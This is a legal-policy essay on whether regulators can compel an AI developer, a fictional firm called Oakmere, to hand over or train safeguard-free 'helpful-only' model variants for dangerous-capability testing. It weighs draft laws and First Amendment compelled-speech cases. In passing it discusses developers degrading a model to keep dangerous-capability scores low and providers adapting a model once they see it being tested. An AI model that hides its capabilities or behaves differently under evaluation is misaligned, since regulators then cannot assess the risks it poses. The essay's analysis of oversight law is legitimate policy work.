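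The American AI Security Act would replace this arrangement with a legal requirement. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain advanced models before releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

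A duty of access to "covered models" would raise the same question as Article 92, because Oakmere could say it had complied by providing the model it planned to release. The duty to hand over information on safety tests would probably still reveal whether Oakmere had tested a helpful-only variant and how that variant scored.

The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for these models. The department might be able to define access to include unfiltered access or a copy the government can modify, as OSHA did with its sampling devices. Its power to require developers to train a variant is more doubtful, since OSHA's rule did not make employers build anything.

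The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is more specific about what the government would receive. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to provide materials on request, such as a model's code, training data and weights. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models. The code, data and weights would all exist before the department asked for them, though it might argue that a helpful-only variant was also necessary for its programme. The department's laboratories could also try to build a variant themselves from the materials they received.

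Anthropic has drafted a bill and showed it to members of Congress in the autumn of 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain disasters would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

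The reported terms do not require developers to make a variant. They would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A helpful-only variant's high test score would not be enough to show that the product with safeguards posed such a risk. The government would also need evidence that attackers could bypass the safeguards or steal the weights.

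Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House in the summer of 2026. He was comparing the bills as a whole, and a law can be stricter about blocking releases or punishing violations without giving the government more power to demand a new model.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on another approach that Senate negotiators were working on in September. Their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block an unsafe model's release, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government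 experts to test their models. Depending on the bill's wording, "work with" could mean anything from answering questions to training a variant.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA. The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

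### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, these laws concentrate on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (companies' published plans for managing the risks of their models). A duty to publish a plan or report an incident does not require a developer to hand over a model or build one.

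*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The New York and Illinois laws take a similar approach. A helpful-only variant would be very useful to an official checking a developer's claim about dangerous capabilities, but the power to check published evidence is much narrower than the power to demand a new model.

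State law might still lead to new variants indirectly. If a developer promised in its published framework to test a helpful-only version of each new model, a state could try to hold it to that promise and so make it build the variant. The developer could avoid this duty by promising less, which is a drawback of basing legal duties on a company's own plans.

### Four ways to write the power

Congress or the EU could pass a law expressly requiring developers to create a variant. This would cover demand 5, and also demand 6 if the law let the regulator set the specification. Developers would no longer gain anything by avoiding helpful-only models, since the regulator could order one anyway. The law would have to define what developers must make, because "helpful-only" has no standard meaning. It could, for example, require the variant to answer nearly all of an agreed set of dangerous requests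 and score about as well as the original on ordinary tests.

The test of ordinary ability would catch a developer that had damaged the whole model to keep its dangerous scores low, but it might miss one that had removed only the model's knowledge of virology. An express duty to build a variant would also make the developer create a dangerous new model against its wishes, and would give it its best opportunity to claim compelled speech.

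A duty to preserve helpful-only checkpoints would burden developers much less than a duty to build them. Storing a file costs much less than training a model, and the regulator would demand only something that already existed. For developers that never make a helpful-only model, the law could require them to keep the last checkpoint from before refusal training, which many would have anyway. That checkpoint might follow instructions badly and need further training before it was useful for testing.

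Preserving checkpoints also creates a security risk, because each one is a model without safeguards that someone could steal. A developer might have to protect a checkpoint for years after last using it. The law could let the duty to preserve checkpoints expire, perhaps once anyone could download models with similar abilities.

If the regulator had the right to modify a copy of the model, it would do the work instead of the developer. The EU's rules already come close to granting this right. The regulator could be confident that nobody had held anything back, and its staff could follow their own specification, which is the main purpose of demand 6. But a body as small as CAISI might lack the staff and computing power to use the right.

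The developer would also have to trust the regulator with its weights. The EU regulation makes this harder by letting the Commission require a provider to switch off the logs that record the Commission's access. The rule is meant to keep the evaluation confidential, and the Future of Life Institute supported it because a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe objected that logs are essential for security and proposed a controlled test environment that keeps them running. A law could satisfy both concerns by having an independent body hold the logs and open them only if someone suspected a theft.

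The last option is to make release conditional on supplying a variant. Developers would not be forced to build one, because they could keep the model off the market instead. Most would probably comply, since they earn money from released models. The American AI Security Act would already generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, so Congress could add a helpful-only variant to what the NSA receives.

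A release condition would do little about models that a developer uses only internally, and OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened during internal tests. It would also come too late for a model whose weights the public can already download. A court might also decide that the condition amounted to compulsion, given how much the developer would lose by refusing.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer could deploy its model if the government didn't finish in time. If the review period began before the NSA received the variant, the developer would benefit from delivering it late. Congress could prevent this by starting the period only when the NSA had everything it needed.

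In urgent cases, the European Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act. This power is similar to a release condition, and refusing access to an existing model could be such a breach. But the power would not solve the problem of demand 5, because refusing to train a new variant would be a breach only if Article 92 required the provider to train it.

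A legislature could combine these options. The least intrusive combination would probably require developers to keep the helpful-only models they make, let the regulator modify a copy when no suitable one exists, and let it order the developer to create a variant only if it could show that neither had worked. EPA's chemical testing similarly moves from simple tests to demanding ones. But all three steps would be hard to fit into a review of 30 or even 60 days.

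## Whether writing code or training a model is speech

If Congress expressly required developers to build safeguard-free variants, Oakmere, the fictional developer, could no longer argue that the regulator lacked the power to order one. It could still argue that the requirement violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. That argument depends on whether writing code or training a model is speech.

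American lawyers separate whether the First Amendment applies to an activity (coverage) from whether the amendment defeats a particular law (protection). The government may restrict or compel some covered speech if it has a good enough reason. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) made coverage the central question for the Third Circuit and re-examined three older cases that people often cite for the idea that code is speech.

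### Encryption programs and a DVD decoder

All three older cases concerned laws that restricted people from publishing code, and none concerned an order to write it.

Daniel Bernstein, a professor, devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but export rules required him to get a government licence before publishing its code. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that Snuffle's source code, the version that people write and can read, was expressive because cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. It gave no opinion on object code, the translated version that a computer can run, because the record contained nothing about how people might express ideas with it.

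The government said it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the majority opinion, thought that regulating the function also meant regulating the expression, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*. *Encryption's Bounty* quotes her objection that, on the government's view, "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" would remove protection. She also asked how the government would treat spoken commands to a computer, a question that is more relevant now that people direct AI models in ordinary English.

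Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had failed to recognise that the basic function of encryption source code is to control computers. He accepted that academics could share such code to show others the "encryption machine" they had built, but he regarded it as a tool. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the majority's opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding, even in California.

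Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The trial judge ruled against him, comparing encryption source code to hardware that encrypts. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), comparing source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Under this approach, the First Amendment covers source code even though it also performs a function. A judge considers that function later, when deciding whether the government has justified the restriction. The Sixth Circuit left the trial court to decide whether the export rules were justified.

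*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is closer to the problem of a helpful-only model, because the program in that case existed to get around a protection. Eric Corley had posted software that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, in both source and object code, although a copyright statute banned the distribution of such tools. As Krause explains, the Second Circuit's reasoning depended on who was communicating with whom:

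- A programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech.
- A program's communication with an ordinary user may be protected, depending on whether it conveys something for the user to think about. The Second Circuit took this from an earlier case about software that told currency traders when to buy and sell.
- Code that one programmer shares with another is speech, and this includes object code if a person could understand it.

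Corley's code was in the last group, but he still lost. The court held that the statute applied to his code because the code could make a computer unlock a DVD, and that this capability was not speech.

### The files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making firearms with a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The company sued, arguing that its files were speech.

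Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while running a program may not be. She also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, though nobody thinks this makes robbery speech.

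Judges in the Third Circuit must now consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed had claimed that its files expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but it had not explained what each type of file did and declined a chance to add those details. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files were speech.

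In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to adopt the *Junger* approach instead. They pointed out that threats and incitement also have practical effects, yet courts treat them as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. They also cited a 2022 case in which the D.C. Circuit observed that every appeals court to consider the question had agreed that writing and sharing code is speech. That observation carries limited weight because neither side in the case disputed the point.

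The petition is right that the two approaches conflict. Under *Junger*, a developer whose code communicates ideas can make the government justify its order. Under *Defense Distributed*, the developer must first show that the specific use of the code is expressive, and a federal judge in Florida adopted that test two weeks after the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless described the ruling as partly good news for technology companies, because the Third Circuit accepted that code can be speech. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices asked New Jersey in September for a response and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The justices had not yet decided whether to take the case.

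### What Apple and its supporters argued in 2016

Unlike the publishing cases, Apple's dispute with the FBI raised the question of whether the government could make a company write code. Apple argued that code is speech and that an order to write it therefore compels speech. It also claimed viewpoint discrimination, which occurs when the government favours one opinion over another. Apple said that its software expressed a view about the value of security and privacy, and that the government wanted new software that expressed the opposite view.

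The Media Institute, a research foundation concerned with free speech, agreed that the order compelled speech. *Brief Amicus Curiae of The Media Institute in Support of Apple, Inc* (Shallman, Wimmer and Willard, 2016) cited a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave people a right of reply in newspapers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because newspaper readers would have seen the replies, whereas Apple could have kept its software at its own headquarters.

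The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a brief for 46 technologists, including Martin Hellman and Ron Rivest, who had helped to invent digital signatures. EFF argued that writing the code was speech, but it emphasized the digital signature that an iPhone requires before it will run new software. Only someone with Apple's secret key can produce this signature, so EFF considered it an endorsement. It compared the order to making someone sign a loyalty oath.

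Andrew Appel, a computer scientist who had given evidence in all three of the older code cases, also signed the brief. In Freedom to Tinker's *Apple/FBI*, he argued that even if the FBI wrote the software itself, the government could not make Apple sign it, because that would make Apple vouch for something it thought unsafe. One reader replied that the signature would only get a machine to run the software, and that nobody would take it as Apple's opinion because everyone knew Apple was acting under a court order.

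Neil Richards, a law professor, also preferred the argument about the signature but thought Apple was wrong to rely on the idea that all code is speech. In a passage that Appel quotes, he wrote that the order might be unconstitutional because it would make Apple authenticate a security update "as true when it was false", and so lie to a customer who trusted it. Richards called the law on this point underdeveloped. One difficulty with his argument is that the customer, San Bernardino County, had agreed to the search.

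The government replied that the software was functional and that only Apple would see it. It said Apple could write whatever it liked in the parts meant for human readers, such as programmers' comments, as long as the software worked. Some victims' relatives, who supported the government, also argued that the code was functional. Judge Pym never ruled on these arguments.

The signature argument would do little to help Oakmere, because an AI model runs on any suitable computer without its developer's signature. A regulator might ask Oakmere to certify how it made a variant, but Oakmere could do so truthfully, and Richards objected only to a false statement. The viewpoint argument fits Oakmere's case better, because a model's refusals reflect its developer's opinion about which requests are dangerous.

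### Training code and examples

Training a model involves several things that might be speech, including the code that runs the training. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour restricting dangerous models but conclude that the First Amendment probably covers developers' training algorithms. Engineers write these algorithms in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with colleagues, and many of the techniques come from graduate courses. Mark and Scher add that a court might treat a company's private code differently from code that an academic such as Bernstein wanted to publish.

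However, Oakmere may not have to write much new code to make a helpful-only variant, because it could probably reuse its existing training code with different examples and settings. Starting a training run would then mostly involve giving instructions to a computer, which *Corley* does not treat as speech.

The examples might give Oakmere a better argument, because they are ordinary text. If the regulator made Oakmere's staff write hundreds of helpful answers to people asking about weapons, the staff would be writing words they strongly objected to. The regulator could avoid this by supplying the examples itself or letting a model generate them. Training the variant on harmless instructions, without the usual examples of refusals, might also be enough.

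### Weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not cover a model's weights. Nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one, and even researchers who study the inside of models understand little of what the numbers do. The weights mostly control how a machine responds to an input, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code. The Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected in *Bernstein*, although Mark and Scher write that it declined to protect it. The court in *Corley* later treated object code as speech when one programmer shares it with another.

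Developers could also argue that weights are information and that information is speech. Josh Blackman made a similar argument about gun files in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) and later repeated it in court as a lawyer for Defense Distributed. He relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling data about doctors' prescriptions and remarked that creating and sharing information is speech.

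Krause read *Sorrell* more narrowly. The Supreme Court had assumed for the sake of its decision that the data were a mere commodity, and it objected to the law because the state was trying to suppress marketing that state officials disliked. She also cited cases about aeronautical charts, which convey a lot of information but have been treated by courts as products because pilots use a chart much as they use a compass. Most people use weights similarly, running the model without looking at the numbers.

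Her five questions produce different answers for training code and weights:

| Question | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is its technical form? | Source code that people can read | Numbers that a program has adjusted |
| How do people use it? | They read it, edit it and run it | They nearly always just run it |
| Who communicates with whom? | Engineers with each other and with a computer | Mainly the developer with a computer |
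| What is it for? | To train a model, and sometimes to explain how | To produce the model's outputs |
| What does it communicate? | A method of training | Little that a person can read directly |

Context could change these answers. A researcher who publishes a model's weights so that others can study how it represents language has a reasonable claim to be communicating with them. Oakmere keeps its weights secret and would train the variant on its own servers for a test, so its claim would be much weaker, both for the variant and for any code it wrote only for that test.

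Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts are functional and whose design may be expressive. They consider the objection that a language model's function and expression cannot be separated, because its function is to produce language. That is a good reason to consider the outputs, but it does not make the weights themselves speech, just as a printing press is a machine even though it exists to produce language.

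### Outputs

A model's outputs look most like speech, because they are usually sentences. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through them. The model has no constitutional rights, and its developer designs it to produce almost any statement, including many that the developer has never considered and would reject. Salib compares the developer to a parent, because a child's remarks are not the parent's speech.

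Mark and Scher agree that courts are unlikely to recognise a model as a speaker, but they think the First Amendment probably covers text that a person uses a model to produce. They rely partly on *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court protected companies' spending on political messages. If people can use money to spread their opinions, they can presumably use a model to do it.

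Mark and Scher recognise that users control a model less closely than a painter controls a brush. Burning a flag in protest is protected expression, but accidentally dropping one into a fire is not, and a model may likewise produce something its user never intended. They think an unpredictable tool can still carry its user's speech. That seems right when someone asks a model for help with a political leaflet and then decides to publish it, but it is less clear when an agent writes and posts hundreds of messages before its user has read any.

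One of the first American courts to consider whether a chatbot's outputs are speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She was not ready to hold that the outputs were speech that early in the case, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

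Oakmere would have trouble claiming the outputs of a test variant as its own speech. The regulator would choose the questions, and Oakmere would not endorse or publish the answers. If a variant produced a plan for making a nerve agent, people would not take it as Oakmere's opinion.

### The choice of values

Oakmere's best claim is probably that it expresses itself by choosing how its model behaves. Developers decide which requests a model should refuse, how it should discuss politics and what tone it should take. Some publish their reasons, as Anthropic has done in a long "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have.

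*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this claim some support. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. A developer could say that it also decides what its product will convey, through training instead of removing posts.

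But a social media platform arranges messages people have already written, whereas a model generates new text the developer has not seen. The majority also did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but also wrote separately. Blackman and Flores quote her as saying that an algorithm may "simply implement" an expressive choice that people have made. She doubted whether this would hold if a platform told an AI tool to remove hateful posts and let a language model decide what was hateful. Her doubt is a problem for developers that train a model on broad principles and leave it to apply them, but less so for those that set a specific rule, such as refusing all requests for help with nerve agents, because a person made that choice.

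Even a deliberate choice may not be expressive. A carmaker that limits a car's top speed has probably acted on an opinion about safety, but the limiter is still a part of the car. This comparison seems to fit a model's refusals about weapons better than a decision about how the model should discuss abortion. The more technical the danger, the more a refusal looks like an ordinary safety feature. Oakmere could reply that the model usually explains its refusals and that these explanations convey the company's position.

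The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's training as manipulation of a product, which helps the government slightly, but it did not decide whether that training was speech.

### The rights of people who use the model

Users may have First Amendment rights in a model's outputs even if the developer has none, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen. As Mark and Scher recount, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court has applied it to the words of foreign propagandists and the dead for the benefit of their audience, though neither can claim the right themselves. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for instance, the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

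Mark and Scher accept this argument only in part. They write that the crash of a falling tree does not become speech just because someone hears it, so someone must still intend to communicate. A user who asks a model for an essay may supply that intention. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison take the stricter view that a model's outputs are not speech because the model intends nothing, and that users therefore have no free-speech right to receive them.

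In *Garcia*, Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, although she would not yet accept that the outputs were speech. A developer can therefore raise its users' rights as well as its own, at least in some cases.

Users' rights would rarely help Oakmere against an order for a test variant, because no member of the public would use the variant. The regulator would ask the questions and read the answers, and it has no First Amendment right to assert against itself. Oakmere's customers would still have the ordinary model. They would have a much better claim if the regulator ordered Oakmere to change that model, for example by making it refuse to discuss an election.

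## Whether a compelled-speech claim would defeat an order for a test variant

Even if a court accepts that training a model is at least partly speech, Oakmere would not automatically win. The court would still have to decide how strong a reason the government needs to make Oakmere train a variant. That depends mainly on whether the order forces Oakmere to deliver a message or burdens its speech only as a side effect.

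### Levels of scrutiny

Courts judge the government's reasons by several standards, called levels of scrutiny.

| Standard | What the government must show | When it usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest that no less restrictive measure would serve | The government dictates a message or regulates speech because of its content |
| Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no unnecessary burden | A rule about conduct burdens speech incidentally |
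| *Zauderer* standard | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, and no undue burden | A company must disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells |
| Rational basis | A legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it | The rule does not burden speech |

*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) is a classic compelled-speech case. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire licence plates because it conflicted with his beliefs. The Supreme Court held that the state could not punish him for refusing to display an ideological message to the public. The state argued that the motto helped police recognise passenger cars, but the Court thought the letters and numbers were enough for that.

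*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court said that making the clinics deliver the government's script changed the content of their speech. It thought the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, partly because the state could have run its own advertising campaign.

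California had asked for the more lenient standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Court let Ohio require him to disclose that they might owe court costs. The standard did not fit the clinics because the notice concerned the state's services, not their own, and because abortion is controversial.

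*Zauderer* suits an order to publish how a model scored on a virology test, since the score is a fact about the product, but it is a poor fit for an order to build a variant. In the San Bernardino case, Clayborn, Godoy and other relatives of people killed in the attack cited *Zauderer* in *Amicus Curiae Brief* and argued that the order to Apple lawfully compelled "commercial speech in the form of functional code". But Apple's software would not have told customers anything, so it is hard to see as a disclosure.

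Even a duty to report can be vulnerable to a compelled-speech claim. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and similar categories, because the court thought the law forced them to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. An AI regulator would therefore be safer asking Oakmere how often its model refuses than asking it to define "harmful".

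### When the burden on speech is incidental

The intermediate standard comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government wanted men to keep their cards so that the draft would run smoothly, a purpose unrelated to suppressing protest.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is more useful to a regulator because it involved compulsion. Law schools had restricted military recruiters in protest at the ban on openly gay service members. Congress threatened to withhold federal funds from universities unless their law schools gave the military the same access as other employers. The schools might have had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court treated this as incidental to a rule about conduct. It thought students could tell that a school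 did not endorse the recruiters it had to allow on campus, and the schools remained free to criticise the military.

The government relied on *FAIR* against Apple. Apple replied that *FAIR* concerned conditions on federal money, and that hosting a recruitment event is very different from writing unwanted code. The first distinction is weak because the Court had said Congress could have imposed the access rule directly. The second is better because the law schools only had to open a service they already ran to one more employer, whereas Apple would have had to make something new.

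Apple argued for strict scrutiny, citing *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). In that case, the Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. It reasoned that requiring people to say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech. Oakmere could argue that an order for a helpful-only variant also changes the content of its speech, because the regulator defines the variant by the answers it will give.

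### Commissioned and ready-made work

In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The designer, Lorie Smith, wanted to make wedding websites, but only for opposite-sex couples, because she believed that marriage was between a man and a woman.

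An AI regulator might copy Colorado's fallback argument. Colorado argued that Smith only had to sell everyone the same commercial product, which she could do by reusing websites she had made for other couples, and that any burden on her speech was incidental. The Court rejected this argument because Smith intended to write and design each website for a particular couple.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) emphasises that Justice Neil Gorsuch distinguished selling goods "on equal terms" from making someone create speech. According to *The Volokh Briefs*, an article on the case, the decision protects only goods and services that are both customised and expressive. *We Do No Such Thing* also describes the decision as narrow.

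This distinction is similar to the one between compelled production and compelled creation, but not identical. Under the discovery rules, Oakmere can resist demand 5 (making a helpful-only variant) simply because the variant does not exist. Under *303 Creative*, it would also have to show that making the variant is expressive. Smith did not have to prove this because Colorado had agreed that her websites would be expressive and that viewers would know they were her work, but a regulator would not concede either point.

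Oakmere could also use another part of the decision. The appeals court had ruled for Colorado partly because Smith's designs were, by definition, unavailable elsewhere. The Supreme Court answered that everyone's voice is unique, and that this does not entitle a state to take it over. A regulator's argument that only Oakmere has the weights and training code would help to prove necessity under the All Writs Act, but it might be less persuasive against a speech claim. The regulator could reply that it wants Oakmere's engineering, not its voice. Payment would not help the regulator, since the Court protected Smith even though she worked for money through a company.

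*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) applies *303 Creative* directly to training. Özden, then a law student, compares Anthropic with Smith because Anthropic's staff write down the values they want Claude to have and make many judgements while training it, such as deciding when a model has become too preachy. Özden treats the model's weights as the finished work.

The comparison is fairly good for an order to rewrite those values. It is less convincing for a helpful-only variant, because Oakmere might only have to leave out the refusal training. Its engineers would still make judgements, but most would be technical, such as whether the variant was still good at chemistry.

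### Applying the standards to the six demands

Handing over the existing checkpoint (demand 1) is like producing emails under a subpoena. The emails contain speech, but the company wrote them for its own reasons, and producing them does not make it say anything new. Oakmere would probably lose a compelled-speech claim against this demand quickly.

Oakmere might have to write a letter to drop its terms of use (demand 2), but under *FAIR* that sort of writing is incidental. Congress could remove the need for a letter by making the terms unenforceable against the regulator. In Anthropic's case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Waiving such a limit does not require a company to express a view.

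Oakmere's claim about its filters (demand 3) is stronger than it first appears. Blocking answers with a filter is a little like a social media platform removing posts, which the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice*. But Oakmere already gives some biology laboratories unfiltered access. The regulator would be asking for the same access that others get, as the military recruiters did in *FAIR*.

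If the regulator modified a copy (demand 4), its own staff would make any expressive choices. Oakmere could still complain that they were distorting its work. As the US Supreme Court recalled in *303 Creative*, the organisers of a Boston parade won with a similar argument when Massachusetts tried to make them include a group they had excluded. But spectators might have taken the group's presence as part of the organisers' message, whereas nobody would assume that a copy altered in a government laboratory expressed Oakmere's views.

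Demand 5 is the first that would make Oakmere create anything, so Oakmere's compelled-speech claim is much more serious here than against earlier demands. Intermediate scrutiny would probably apply if the order set a technical goal, such as a model that does not refuse but keeps its other abilities, and let Oakmere choose the method. Oakmere would cite *Riley* to argue for strict scrutiny. The regulator seems to have the better argument, because it would want the variant's answers only as evidence of what the model can do.

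The outcome for demand 6 depends on the specification. Extra training in virology is a technical instruction, and a court might treat it much like demand 5. But a regulator studying election interference might order a variant trained to praise one candidate or to stir up hostility between ethnic groups. Oakmere would then be building particular political messages into a model, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The regulator would also find it hard to justify such a specification, since Anthropic ran its influence-campaign test on ordinary helpful-only variants and gave them their political aims as instructions.

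### A model that only the regulator uses

The regulator's best answer to a claim about demand 5 or 6 is that no member of the public would read the variant's outputs, whereas Maynard's car carried New Hampshire's motto on public roads. The government made a similar argument in 2016 about the code it wanted from Apple.

Apple answered that speech does not need an audience. It cited *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had displayed an upside-down American flag, although the agreed facts did not show that any member of the general public had seen it. But he had hung the flag in his window, where passers-by could see it, whereas Oakmere's variant would run on a closed server.

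Secrecy alone cannot settle the question. An official who made someone swear a political oath with nobody else present would surely be compelling speech. The oath is objectionable because the person must affirm a belief. Oakmere would not affirm anything by training a variant under a court order, and it could publicly condemn the order while complying with it, as the law schools could condemn the military's policy.

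The regulator could also argue that its purpose is unrelated to any message. A police officer who asks a driver to recite the alphabet is testing whether he is drunk. The comparison is imperfect because the regulator would check whether the variant's instructions for making a toxin were correct, so their content would matter. But it would check them to measure a danger, not to persuade anyone of what the variant wrote.

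Oakmere would reply that the government could use the same power for much worse purposes. Apple warned that the government's theory would let a state make an artist paint a poster or an author write a book for any permissible purpose, such as promoting public health. Özden imagines a "Patriotic AI Act" that requires every model to support the current administration and discourage users from reading criticism of the government. If training had no First Amendment protection, developers would have little basis for challenging such a law on their own behalf.

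That risk gives judges a good reason not to say that training is never speech. The same process can teach a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and to discuss a president fairly, so a judge who looked only at the technique would find it difficult to protect one and not the other. A judge could instead look at what the government wants the model for. The imagined law would change what millions of people read, whereas a test order would leave the public's model alone. A court could reinforce that limit by forbidding the regulator to use the variant for anything except the test.

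### The Pentagon's demand for a working model

The Pentagon wanted a model to use, and may have wanted Anthropic to train different values into that model. Rozenshtein wrote that if training decisions are editorial choices, forced retraining would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. He considered the question unsettled.

FIRE (2026) and four other groups, including EFF and the Cato Institute, were more confident in a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that making Claude express ideas that Anthropic does not wish to express is "classic compelled speech". They also argued that the government cannot force AI models to run without technical safeguards, just as it cannot tell newspapers what to print.

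Taken literally, the comparison with newspapers would protect Oakmere from demand 3 as well as demand 5. But the groups' examples concern what the Pentagon might do with Claude. In one, Claude chooses targets and launches missiles without human involvement. In another, it searches social media for anonymous criticism of the government and identifies who wrote it. A safety tester could give a variant similar tasks in a simulation, without real missiles or critics.

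The two situations are similar in ways that may weaken a regulator's case. The Pentagon's use of Claude, like a regulator's test, would have been hidden from the public, and few people would have taken a list of military targets as a statement by Anthropic. The real difference is that the Pentagon wanted a model to act, for as long as it was in service, on values that Anthropic rejected, while a regulator would need its variant only until the test was over.

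Özden found a weakness in an earlier brief by EFF and others, which based the claim on Claude's outputs. If only the outputs are speech, the Pentagon could perhaps have made Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, because the Pentagon would then have been running the model. Keeping a test variant on Oakmere's servers reduces the risk of theft, but by the same reasoning it also gives Oakmere a slightly better claim that the outputs are its own. If training itself is speech, as Özden argues, it makes no difference who runs the model.

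The Pentagon litigation has not settled whether forced retraining would be compelled speech. The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct" was at issue. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government, arguing that private companies should not dictate the terms of war (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). That argument concerns who should control military technology and does not answer the speech claim.

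Lin ruled for Anthropic under the First Amendment, but on the ground that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. She relied on officials' attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and on the timing of the sanctions, which came a day after Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms. In the parallel case, the D.C. Circuit found no retaliation.

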